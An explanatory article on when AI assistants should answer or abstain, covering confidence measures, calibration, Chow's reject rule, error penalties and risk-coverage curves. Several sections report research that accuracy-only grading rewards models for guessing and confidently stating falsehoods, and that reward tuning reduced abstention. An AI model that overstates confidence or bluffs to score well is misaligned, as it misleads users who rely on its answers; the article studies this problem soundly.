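# When AI Assistants Should Answer or Abstain: Thresholds, Penalties for Error, and Outside Audits

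## The choice between answering and abstaining

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and generates new text. When someone asks an assistant a factual question, it can answer or abstain. Abstaining means withholding an answer for lack of confidence, for example by saying "I don't know". The better choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how bad a wrong answer would be.

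Suppose the question is how many grams of paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and the assistant is 60% sure of its best answer. In a pub quiz it should answer. A wrong answer scores the same as a blank, and a right one earns a point. If the question comes from somebody with a fever and a box of tablets, a 40% chance of a wrong dose is a serious risk, while "I don't know, check the leaflet" costs that person a minute. The assistant has the same information in both cases, and only the price of an error has changed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, draw a similar contrast between an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, and an invented weight limit for a lift. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.)

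### What counts as abstaining

Several other responses resemble abstaining but have different causes. An assistant that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to explain it, but it refuses because of the potential harm, not because it is unsure. An assistant may also ask for clarification when a question leaves out something it needs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests built around unanswerable questions, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question omits, so the sensible reply is to ask for it. Hedging gives an answer with a warning attached, so a reader told "probably 4 grams, but I'm not certain" still receives a number.

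Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts both plain expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm as abstention, and adds a category of partial abstention for replies that disclaim an answer and then offer one. Kirichenko and colleagues treat safety refusals separately but include caveats. The narrow definition, withholding an answer for lack of confidence, suits a question about penalties because a scoring rule must classify each reply as right, wrong or withheld. The definition also affects comparisons between figures, since an assistant that hedges constantly but never withholds an answer would have a high abstention rate on a broad definition and a rate of zero on the narrow one. Even with a fixed definition, the replies still have to be classified. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model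 for this, and its labels agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

### Ten questions

Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, however one measures it. The table below shows ten questions and three assistants, all invented. The assistants give the same forced answers, which are the answers they give when told never to abstain, and six of the ten are right. They differ only in their confidence in each answer.

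| Question | Forced answer | Calibrated assistant | Overconfident assistant | Uniform assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | wrong | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| 7 | right | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| 8 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 60% |
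| 10 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 60% |

If each assistant answers only when its confidence is above 70%, the calibrated assistant answers questions 1 to 5. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 50%, and its answered accuracy, the share of those answers that are right, is 80%. The overconfident assistant answers everything, so its coverage is 100% and its answered accuracy is 60%. The uniform assistant answers nothing, so its coverage is zero and its answered accuracy is undefined. Because neither figure means much alone, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report coverage together with the error rate among answered questions, which is one minus answered accuracy.

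Calibration is how closely an assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. The calibrated assistant gives 80% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. The overconfident assistant's confidence is 15 points too high on the first five questions and 35 points too high on the rest. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. For the overconfident assistant, it is 25 points. The uniform assistant also has no calibration error, because it gives 60% to every answer and 60% of its answers are right.

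That makes it calibrated but useless for deciding what to answer, so a separate measure, called AUROC or ROC AUC, is used for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the calibrated assistant, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, which gives (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

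The overconfident assistant also has a ranking quality of 0.71, because its confidence scores are inflated but in the same order as the calibrated assistant's. Raising its cut-off from 70% to 90% corrects for this, and it then answers exactly the questions that the calibrated assistant answers. No cut-off will help the uniform assistant, because its ranking quality is 0.5. Good calibration does not imply good answers either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and attaches 0% confidence to each answer has no calibration error.

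### How researchers measure a model's confidence

In practice, researchers have to extract confidence percentages from the model, and there are many ways to do it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods on medical consultations. Ten were based on the probabilities of words, thirteen on agreement among repeated answers, and four on the model's statements about itself.

**Token probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This gives long answers low scores just because they are long, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which removes the effect of length. The score still depends on the wording, and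 a model that is certain of the fact may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Average ranking quality also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76, so changing the text did more than rescale the scores.

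In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer, then showed them the question with that answer and asked whether it was true or false. **P(True)** is the probability the model gives to "true". This avoids the problem of wording because each option is a single token. Papers differ in how they calculate it. If a model puts 45% on "true", 15% on "false" and the rest on other tokens, Terven and colleagues' method compares only the two options and yields 0.75, whereas *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of "true" directly, which is 0.45. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) separated right from wrong answers, and did so better in larger models, although models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers.

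The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which gives its **verbal confidence**. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* includes the question and the model's own answer, and asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Other researchers, including Kim and Kang, ask for the answer and its probability in one reply. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but the stated confidence is itself generated text and isn't guaranteed to track the chance that the answer is right.

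**Agreement among repeated answers.** Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. If nine tries in ten give the same answer, confidence is high; if the answers scatter, it is low. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined this by grouping answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and then measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups. In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. Across 30 combinations of task and model, the method reached a ranking quality of 0.79, against 0.70 for P(True). More tries will not help when a model has absorbed a common misconception, because it gives the same wrong answer every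 time and the agreement registers as high confidence.

The ranking of the measures depends on how they are evaluated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them on the same cases using gpt-4.1-mini. On 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement had the strongest correlation with being right (0.31, against 0.21 for verbal confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but verbal confidence was the best guide to which answers to keep. With so few questions, all of these differences could be due to chance. On math competition problems, where the model got almost nothing right, it gave a usable verbal score in only 3 of 50 cases, and those scores averaged 92%. None of the three measures was reliable enough to use alone in deciding when to abstain.

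### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

In pretraining, the first of two broad training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The model picks up spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't. If the text mentions that birthday once or never, the model still has to predict some date. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get roughly a fifth or more of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors.

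The second stage is tuning, also called post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which the model first imitates example replies, then trains on people's preferences between replies, and finally receives rewards for answers that a program can verify. Tuning could teach a model to abstain, and it does reduce falsehoods, but it can also disturb calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reprints OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning (training by reward), the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, but they matched less closely afterward.

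Whether tuning teaches abstention depends on what developers reward and measure. The most common measure is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. It gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A guess is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the birthday example again. A random date has one chance in 365 of being right, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses scores a few points that a model that abstains does not. Kalai and colleagues generalize the result. If the right answer is among a finite number of candidates, then whatever a test-taker believes about which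 one it is, at least one candidate must have a positive chance of being right, and offering it beats abstaining.

The effect is visible in real scores. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, they measured two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |

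Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors as the other model and was right half as often when it answered.

Test scores affect models because developers use them to choose data, methods and finished models, and most prominent tests give no credit for abstaining. The argument predicts that this makes models abstain less, and there is some evidence from training. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of open models through its tuning stages and found that the last stage, which rewards verifiably right answers, made the models abstain less often on unanswerable questions. Results from one family of models cannot establish that the reward was the reason.

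Grading only by errors would be no better, since a model that always abstained would have a perfect record. A sensible score has to penalize wrong answers, and the size of the penalty sets a threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ordering vague because it doesn't specify how far apart the three are. The first question is how to set the threshold, given how harmful errors are and how unreliable measured confidence can be. The second is whether companies' deployed assistants abstain as often as the companies' statements about errors imply. The third is whether someone outside the company, who sees the replies and perhaps a few probabilities, can check this.

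## How reward and penalty fix the threshold

To set the threshold, one has to put a number on each outcome. Suppose a right answer earns *R* points, a wrong one loses *L*, and abstaining is worth *A*, which may be positive, negative or zero. If the assistant's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *R* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is worth

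*pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points, and it beats abstaining when this is more than *A*. Gathering the terms in *p* gives *p*(*R* + *L*) > *L* + *A*, so the assistant should answer when

*p* > (*L* + *A*)/(*R* + *L*).

The numerator is how many more points an abstention scores than a wrong answer, and the denominator is how many more points a right answer scores than a wrong one. The threshold *t* is therefore the abstention's position on a scale where a wrong answer is 0 and a right answer is 1. If "I don't know" scores almost as low as an error, *t* is close to 0 and the assistant should guess freely. If it scores almost as high as the right answer, *t* is close to 1.

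When a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, the formula becomes *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With a penalty of 3, one error cancels three right answers, so answering raises the expected score only if the assistant is right more than three times for every error. (An early version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would give a threshold of two thirds.) With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the score is ordinary accuracy. A recent measure called the net score subtracts one point per error, which sets the threshold at 0.5 for every question. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than a threshold of 0, but too inflexible to suit every use.

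### Penalties and abstention rewards

The threshold stays the same if an examiner adds the same number to the payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, or multiplies all three by the same positive number. Either way, the payoff for abstaining remains the same fraction of the way from the payoff for a wrong answer to the payoff for a right one. The examiner can therefore replace a penalty for errors with an equivalent reward for abstaining without changing the test-taker's best strategy.

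In their own tests, Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* changes these to 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), so a wrong answer loses exactly the penalty *L* that belongs to the threshold *t*. For example, if abstaining earns 0.75 points, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 0.25, 0 and −0.75 after the subtraction, and 1, 0 and −3 after the division.

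The ten invented questions from the previous section can be scored on both scales. At a threshold of 0.75, the calibrated assistant answers five questions, gets four right and abstains on the rest. It scores 4 − 3 = 1 with a penalty of 3 per error, and 4 + 5 × 0.75 = 7.75 with 75% credit for abstaining. If it answered all ten, it would get six right and four wrong, scoring −6 on the penalty scale and 6 on the reward scale. A system that never answers scores 0 on the penalty scale and 7.5 on the reward scale. Both scales rank the three strategies in the same order, but 7.75 out of 10 looks like a good score and 1 looks like a bad one, so readers need the always-abstain score to interpret either.

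Kalai and colleagues chose to reward abstaining because the incentive is easier to grasp. With 75% credit for abstaining, a test-taker should guess when more than 75% sure. Rewarding abstaining and penalizing errors are equivalent for an ideal test-taker, but only experiments can show whether language models respond the same way to both wordings.

### Chow's rule

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. C. K. Chow published an optimum rule for character-reading machines in 1957 and worked out its consequences in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. These machines compute the probability that an image belongs to each possible class, such as each letter of the alphabet. They can also reject the image, the field's term for abstaining.

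Chow assumed the same ordering of outcomes as OpenAI's rules for its models. Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, restate Chow's rule for quantum physics, where an experimenter may discard inconclusive measurements. In their simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a right decision, 1 for an error and *d*, a value between 0 and 1, for a rejection. Reporting a class that has probability *p* carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, which is lower than *d* when *p* is above 1 − *d*. The machine should therefore report the most probable class if its probability exceeds 1 − *d*, and otherwise reject. At exactly 1 − *d*, the two choices have the same average penalty.

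Chow's *d* is the distance from the score for a right answer down to the score for abstaining, as a fraction of the distance between the scores for right and wrong answers. The threshold *t* is the remaining fraction, so *t* = 1 − *d*. In terms of the penalty *L*, *d* = 1/(1 + *L*), and therefore *L* = (1 − *d*)/*d*.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Chow's rejection cost *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
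| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, write the same quantity with a separate cost for every outcome. They take the cost of rejecting minus the cost of a right decision, and divide it by the cost of an error minus the cost of a right decision. Combes and Ferrie use "rejection threshold" for the cost *d* itself, so a low threshold in their paper makes the system reject more, whereas a low *t* makes it answer more.

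With only two classes, rejection is worthwhile only if *d* is below one half. The more probable class has a probability of at least 50%, so reporting it gives an average loss of at most 0.5. Combes and Ferrie point out that even a coin toss is better than rejection when *d* is above one half. Abstaining on a true-or-false question is therefore justified only if the penalty for an error is larger than the reward for a right answer. With *k* options, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/*k*, and abstaining makes sense only if the penalty is above 1/(*k* − 1). A five-option exam that deducts a quarter of a point per error is exactly at that limit, so a blind guess scores zero on average and any real hint makes the expected score positive.

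An open question such as "When was this person born?" has so many possible answers that the most likely one may have only a 1% chance of being right, so even a tiny penalty for a wrong answer can justify abstaining. Much of the literature nevertheless keeps *d* below one half for any number of classes. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) explain in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that this limit suits applications where a wrong classification does harm, because it makes rejecting strictly better whenever the system has less than an even chance of being right.

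### What each abstention buys

Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases abstentions, and Chow derived the exact relation between the two. Suppose an assistant is asked 100 true-or-false questions, and its confidence is calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

| Threshold | Abstentions | Errors | Errors avoided by the latest 20 abstentions | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
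| 0.5 | 0 | 25 | | 75% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 16 | 9 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 9 | 7 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 4 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 1 | undefined |

The first 20 abstentions prevent nine errors and the last 20 prevent one. This is because when the threshold rises slightly above *t*, the assistant also abstains on questions where its confidence is almost exactly *t*. A share 1 − *t* of those answers would have been wrong, so each extra abstention prevents 1 − *t* errors on average, which is *d*. A plot of errors against abstentions therefore falls with a slope of *d* at every point, and readers can work out the threshold from its steepness. At a threshold of 0.5 the assistant gives up two answers to prevent one error, and at 0.9 it gives up ten.

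Raising the threshold avoids errors but also loses right answers. The best threshold is where the number of right answers lost per error avoided equals the penalty for an error, with each right answer earning 1 point. If an error loses 4 points, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8. In the table, that threshold leaves 36 right answers and 4 errors, for a score of 36 − 16 = 20. A threshold of 0.7 gives 51 − 36 = 15, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 19 − 4 = 15.

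Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. At a threshold of 1, the system answers nothing and makes no errors. As the threshold falls, the system answers more questions, and each new batch adds errors equal to its size times the value of *d* at that point. In the example, the first 20 questions have an average *d* of 0.05 and add one error, and the next 20 have an average of 0.15 and add three, which gives the four errors in the table. The calculation doesn't require an answer key, but it works only if the confidence is calibrated.

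A coverage target implies a penalty for errors. A company that wants its assistant to answer 60 of these 100 questions has to set the threshold at 0.7, which makes the penalty for an error about 2.3 times the reward for a right answer, even if nobody chose that figure. Combes and Ferrie make a similar point about experiments that fix the share of inconclusive results in advance.

A target for answered accuracy is easier to misread, because answered accuracy is an average over everything the assistant answers, while the threshold applies to the least certain answer it still gives. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 gives an answered accuracy of 90%, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 95%. The gap between threshold and accuracy depends on how the confidence is spread, so the same accuracy target implies different penalties on easy and hard sets of questions. Some researchers aim for the fewest rejections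 that still reach a required accuracy, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that the best solution to that problem need not be Chow's rule.

Setting no penalty for abstaining has the same flaw as grading only by errors. If discarding a measurement carries no penalty, an experimenter minimizes losses by discarding all of them, and Combes and Ferrie ask why anyone would then run the experiment.

### When one error is worse than another

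So far every error has carried the same penalty. Medical screening is the standard example of errors with different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed disease, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a referral to a specialist, and let *p* now be the probability that the patient is ill. The average penalty is then 10*p* for saying "healthy" and 2(1 − *p*) for saying "ill".

| Probability of illness | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "ill" | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
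|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | "healthy" |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1 | "healthy" or refer |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 | refer |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1 | "ill" or refer |
| 80% | 8.0 | 0.4 | 1 | "ill" |

Answering "healthy" is better than referring the patient when 10*p* < 1, or *p* is below 0.1. Answering "ill" is better than referring when 2(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* is above 0.5. Between these cut-offs, the system should refer. Because it must be more than 90% sure to answer "healthy" but only more than 50% sure to answer "ill", its confidence in its best answer is no longer enough to determine whether it should refer. At 80% confidence, for example, it should answer if its best answer is "ill" but refer the patient if it is "healthy".

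Without the option to refer, the two verdicts have the same expected penalty at *p* = 1/6, a point that depends only on the ratio of the two error penalties. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the general expression for this boundary and notes that the rejection thresholds differ from each other when the error penalties are unequal. At the boundary, each verdict has an expected penalty of about 1.67. If the penalty for referral were higher than that, the system should never refer. When both errors carry a penalty of 1, the same calculation gives Chow's limit of one half.

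Charoenphakdee and colleagues found a way to build such a band when both errors carry the same penalty. They combine two classifiers that never abstain. In the screening example, one would label a case "ill" whenever the probability is above 0.1, and the other only when it is above 0.5. The system reports the label if the two match and refers the case if they differ. Neither classifier has to estimate the probability, because each only has to learn which side of its cut-off a case falls on.

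When an assistant answers in words, some errors can also be worse than others. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a lift can carry 800 kg and a 40% chance that it can carry only 600 kg. The penalty is 50 for overstating the limit, 1 for understating it, and 2 for abstaining by saying "check the plate". The expected penalty is 20 for answering 800 and 0.6 for answering 600. The assistant should therefore answer 600, even though 800 is more probable, because 0.6 is also below the penalty for abstaining. All these cases follow the general form of Chow's rule given in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025), which is to abstain when the expected penalty for the answer reaches the penalty for abstaining.

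Numerical answers can be scored by the size of their error instead of as right or wrong. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) study systems that predict a number and are penalized by the square of their error. The best prediction is the mean of the plausible values, and the system should abstain when their variance is greater than the penalty for abstaining.

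### Averaging over thresholds rewards honest confidence

A score with a single threshold tests only whether an assistant's confidence is high enough to answer. At a threshold of 0.75, an assistant that reports 80% confidence gets the same result as one that reports 99%, because both answer. Scoring the same answers at many thresholds distinguishes more levels of confidence. In the limit, it produces a proper scoring rule, a score that a forecaster maximizes on average by reporting its true probability.

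Let the assistant give an answer and a stated confidence *q*. For every threshold *t* between 0 and 1, the examiner counts the answer as given if *q* is above *t* and as withheld otherwise, then applies the payoffs 1, *t* and 0. The assistant's final score is the average over all thresholds. A right answer earns 1 point at every threshold below *q* and *t* points at every threshold above it, which averages to *q* + (1 − *q*²)/2. A wrong answer earns nothing below *q* and *t* above it, which averages to (1 − *q*²)/2. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected score is

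*pq* + (1 − *q*²)/2.

The expected score's derivative with respect to the stated confidence *q* is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the assistant's actual confidence, so the score is highest at *q* = *p*. This is because an honest report leads to the better choice between answering and abstaining at every threshold, while a dishonest one leads to the worse choice at every threshold between *p* and *q*. An assistant that is 60% sure but states 90% answers at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, where it should abstain, and loses 0.045 points on average. In general, the loss is half the squared gap between *p* and *q*.

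The averaged score is a different form of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The averaged score equals 1 for a right answer or 0.5 for a wrong one, minus half the Brier score. It therefore rewards both knowing more and stating confidence accurately. On the ten invented questions, the calibrated assistant averages 0.70, the uniform assistant 0.68 and the overconfident one 0.66. The overconfident assistant ranks its answers as well as the calibrated one does, but it comes last because the score depends on the stated confidence values as well as their order.

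Penalties and abstention rewards are interchangeable at any one threshold, but not when scores are averaged across thresholds. On the penalty scale, an error loses 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so the highest thresholds dominate the average, and a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% loses an unlimited amount. Stating confidence honestly is still the best strategy, because it is best at each threshold separately, but the totals are different. Summed over the ten questions, they are 2.9 for the calibrated assistant, 2.3 for the uniform one and 1.3 for the overconfident one. Anyone who averages results over several penalties is choosing how much weight to give the strict ones.

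### What the rule assumes

The derivation assumes the payoffs are known. An examiner can announce them, which is why Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, but users rarely state theirs. An assistant that cannot tell its users apart should average their penalties, not their thresholds. Suppose half of them would lose 1 point from an error and half would lose 9. The average penalty is 5, which gives a threshold of 0.83, while the average of the two thresholds is only 0.7. The common threshold is therefore closer to that of the users with more to lose, and the others get fewer answers than they would like.

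When the costs of errors and abstentions are unknown, a system's designers can limit abstentions directly, but a single overall limit can let the system abstain much more often on one class than on another. Guan and colleagues tested this on data about abalone, a shellfish, with 335 examples of a rare class and 3,842 of a common one. An earlier method, with a 10% overall limit and equal error costs, abstained on 30% of the rare class and 8% of the common one. Their own method sets a limit for each class, and with both limits at 10% it abstained on 9% of the rare class and 10% of the common one. Someone still has to choose these limits, and that choice involves a judgment about costs.

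The rule also needs a correct probability. Guan and colleagues note that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it loses its optimality when the estimates contain errors. For any one decision, however, the estimate only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. An assistant that serves many thresholds needs accurate estimates along the whole scale.

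Another assumption is that each decision can be made separately. A long reply may contain ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, so every claim meets a threshold of 0.9. But if the claims are independent and one error spoils the whole reply, the reply has only a 60% chance of being right, which is below the threshold. Decisions also affect each other when abstentions use up something scarce. If a clinic can see 20 referred patients a day, it should get the 20 who would benefit most from referral. On a busy day, this may exclude some patients whom the fixed cut-offs would have referred.

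The basic formula gives abstaining the same value every time. Cheng and colleagues restate Chow's rule with a penalty for abstaining that varies from case to case, so the threshold varies too. If the user loses *k* points when the assistant abstains, the threshold is (*L* − *k*)/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. When *L* is 9, the threshold is 0.9 for a user who loses nothing by waiting and 0.5 for a user who loses 4 points because the decision cannot wait.

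### When the user can check the answer or ask elsewhere

An easy way to check answers lowers the threshold, often by a great deal. Suppose a check subtracts *k* points from the user's score and always exposes a wrong answer, leaving the user otherwise no worse off than after "I don't know". A checked answer is then worth 1 − *k* if right and −*k* if wrong, or *p* − *k* on average, so the assistant should answer whenever *p* is above *k*. With a penalty of 9 and a *k* of 0.05, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.05. For example, a user can check a suggested crossword solution against the grid, so even a wild guess is welcome.

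Imperfect checks help much less. If the check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a right answer, each remaining error still carries a 9-point penalty, and the threshold is 0.5. This calculation also assumes that the user checks the answer. If the user copies it straight into a report, the threshold is still 0.9, even if checking would have been easy.

The possibility of asking elsewhere can move the threshold either way, because it changes what an abstention is worth. Let the other source be right with probability *b* and let asking it cost *k*. An abstention is then worth *b* − (1 − *b*)*L* − *k*, and putting this in the place of *A* in the original formula gives

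*t* = *b* − *k*/(1 + *L*).

The assistant should answer if it is more likely to be right than the source the user would otherwise ask, with a small allowance for the trouble of asking. Suppose the penalty for an error is 9 and the deduction for asking elsewhere is 0.5. If the user can ask a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.93. If the alternative is a web forum that is right 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.75, because the forum will probably give the user a worse answer than the assistant would.

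Soen describes the corresponding arrangement between machines, in which a system hands the questions it rejects to a second model and must count that model's errors against the choice to reject. The second model may do very well on some questions and poorly on others, so the threshold then depends on the question even if the penalty stays the same.

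## Setting a threshold when confidence is only an estimate

Chow's rule compares the threshold with the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate of that probability. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, so the threshold is 0.75. An assistant reports 90% confidence on a batch of questions but gets only 70% right. It answers because 0.9 is above the threshold. At 90% accuracy it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per question, but it actually averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which is worse than abstaining.

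The same overconfidence would do no harm at a penalty of 1. The threshold would be 0.5, below both 90% and 70%, and answering would earn 0.4 points on average.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each reported confidence with the share of answers the system got right at that level on questions with known answers. Suppose there is a second batch on which the assistant reports 97% confidence and gets 85% right. After recalibration, the batches' confidences become 70% and 85%, so the assistant abstains on the first and answers the second, earning 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.4 points per question on the second. Raising the cut-off to 95% instead has the same effect, as a higher cut-off did for the overconfident assistant in the first section, because the batch with the higher reported confidence is also the more accurate one.

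Now suppose the 90% batch consists of 50 questions about capital cities, where the assistant is right 95% of the time, and 50 about drug doses, where it is right 45% of the time. The average is still 70%. Answering only the capitals would earn 40 points, answering everything would lose 20, and abstaining on everything would score zero. Since all 100 questions have the same confidence score, a single cut-off must accept or reject them together. Recalibration can therefore prevent the 20-point loss but can't earn the 40 points.

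In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. They trace the shortfall to five sources: noise in the data, a model too limited for the task, errors in the ranking, small samples, and losses from implementation or changed conditions. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does little to close the gap. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) summarizes tests on synthetic data and images in which only methods that could reorder the scores, for example by using features of the input, reduced ranking errors.

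### Separate cut-offs for separate classes

In the example, the subject of the question is such a feature, and a developer who sets the cut-off at 75% for capitals and 95% for doses gets the 40 points. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes this remedy for classifiers, with one threshold for each class. Suppose a classifier overstates the probability of class A and understates that of class B where the two overlap. A single threshold then accepts some A labels it should reject and rejects some B labels it should accept. Moving that threshold in either direction fixes one error and worsens the other, but setting a higher threshold for A and a lower one for B fixes both.

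The algorithm starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing. It then tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that adds the most accuracy per additional rejection. It repeats this until no change helps or the rejections reach a limit. This search can miss the best combination of thresholds.

In the test, two classifiers sorted 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of farmland near Feltwell, England, into sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. Five separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. However, the researchers tuned both rules on the same pixels they used to compare them, which weakens the comparison because it favors the rule with more thresholds to adjust.

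### The risk-coverage curve

To judge a confidence score independently of any one cut-off, we need to see how it performs at every cut-off. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call classification with the option to abstain "selective classification" and describe a system by its coverage and its selective risk. When every error counts the same, selective risk is the error rate among the answered questions. The risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage as the cut-off varies.

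*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes how to draw the curve by sorting the test questions from most to least confident, then plotting, at each step down the list, the error rate so far against the share of questions covered so far. Among the three invented assistants from the first section, the calibrated one has a 20% error rate at 50% coverage and 40% at full coverage. The overconfident assistant has the same curve because its scores put the questions in the same order. The uniform assistant gives every question the same score, so it can offer only full coverage, with a 40% error rate. The curve therefore shows ranking quality and raw accuracy, but not calibration.

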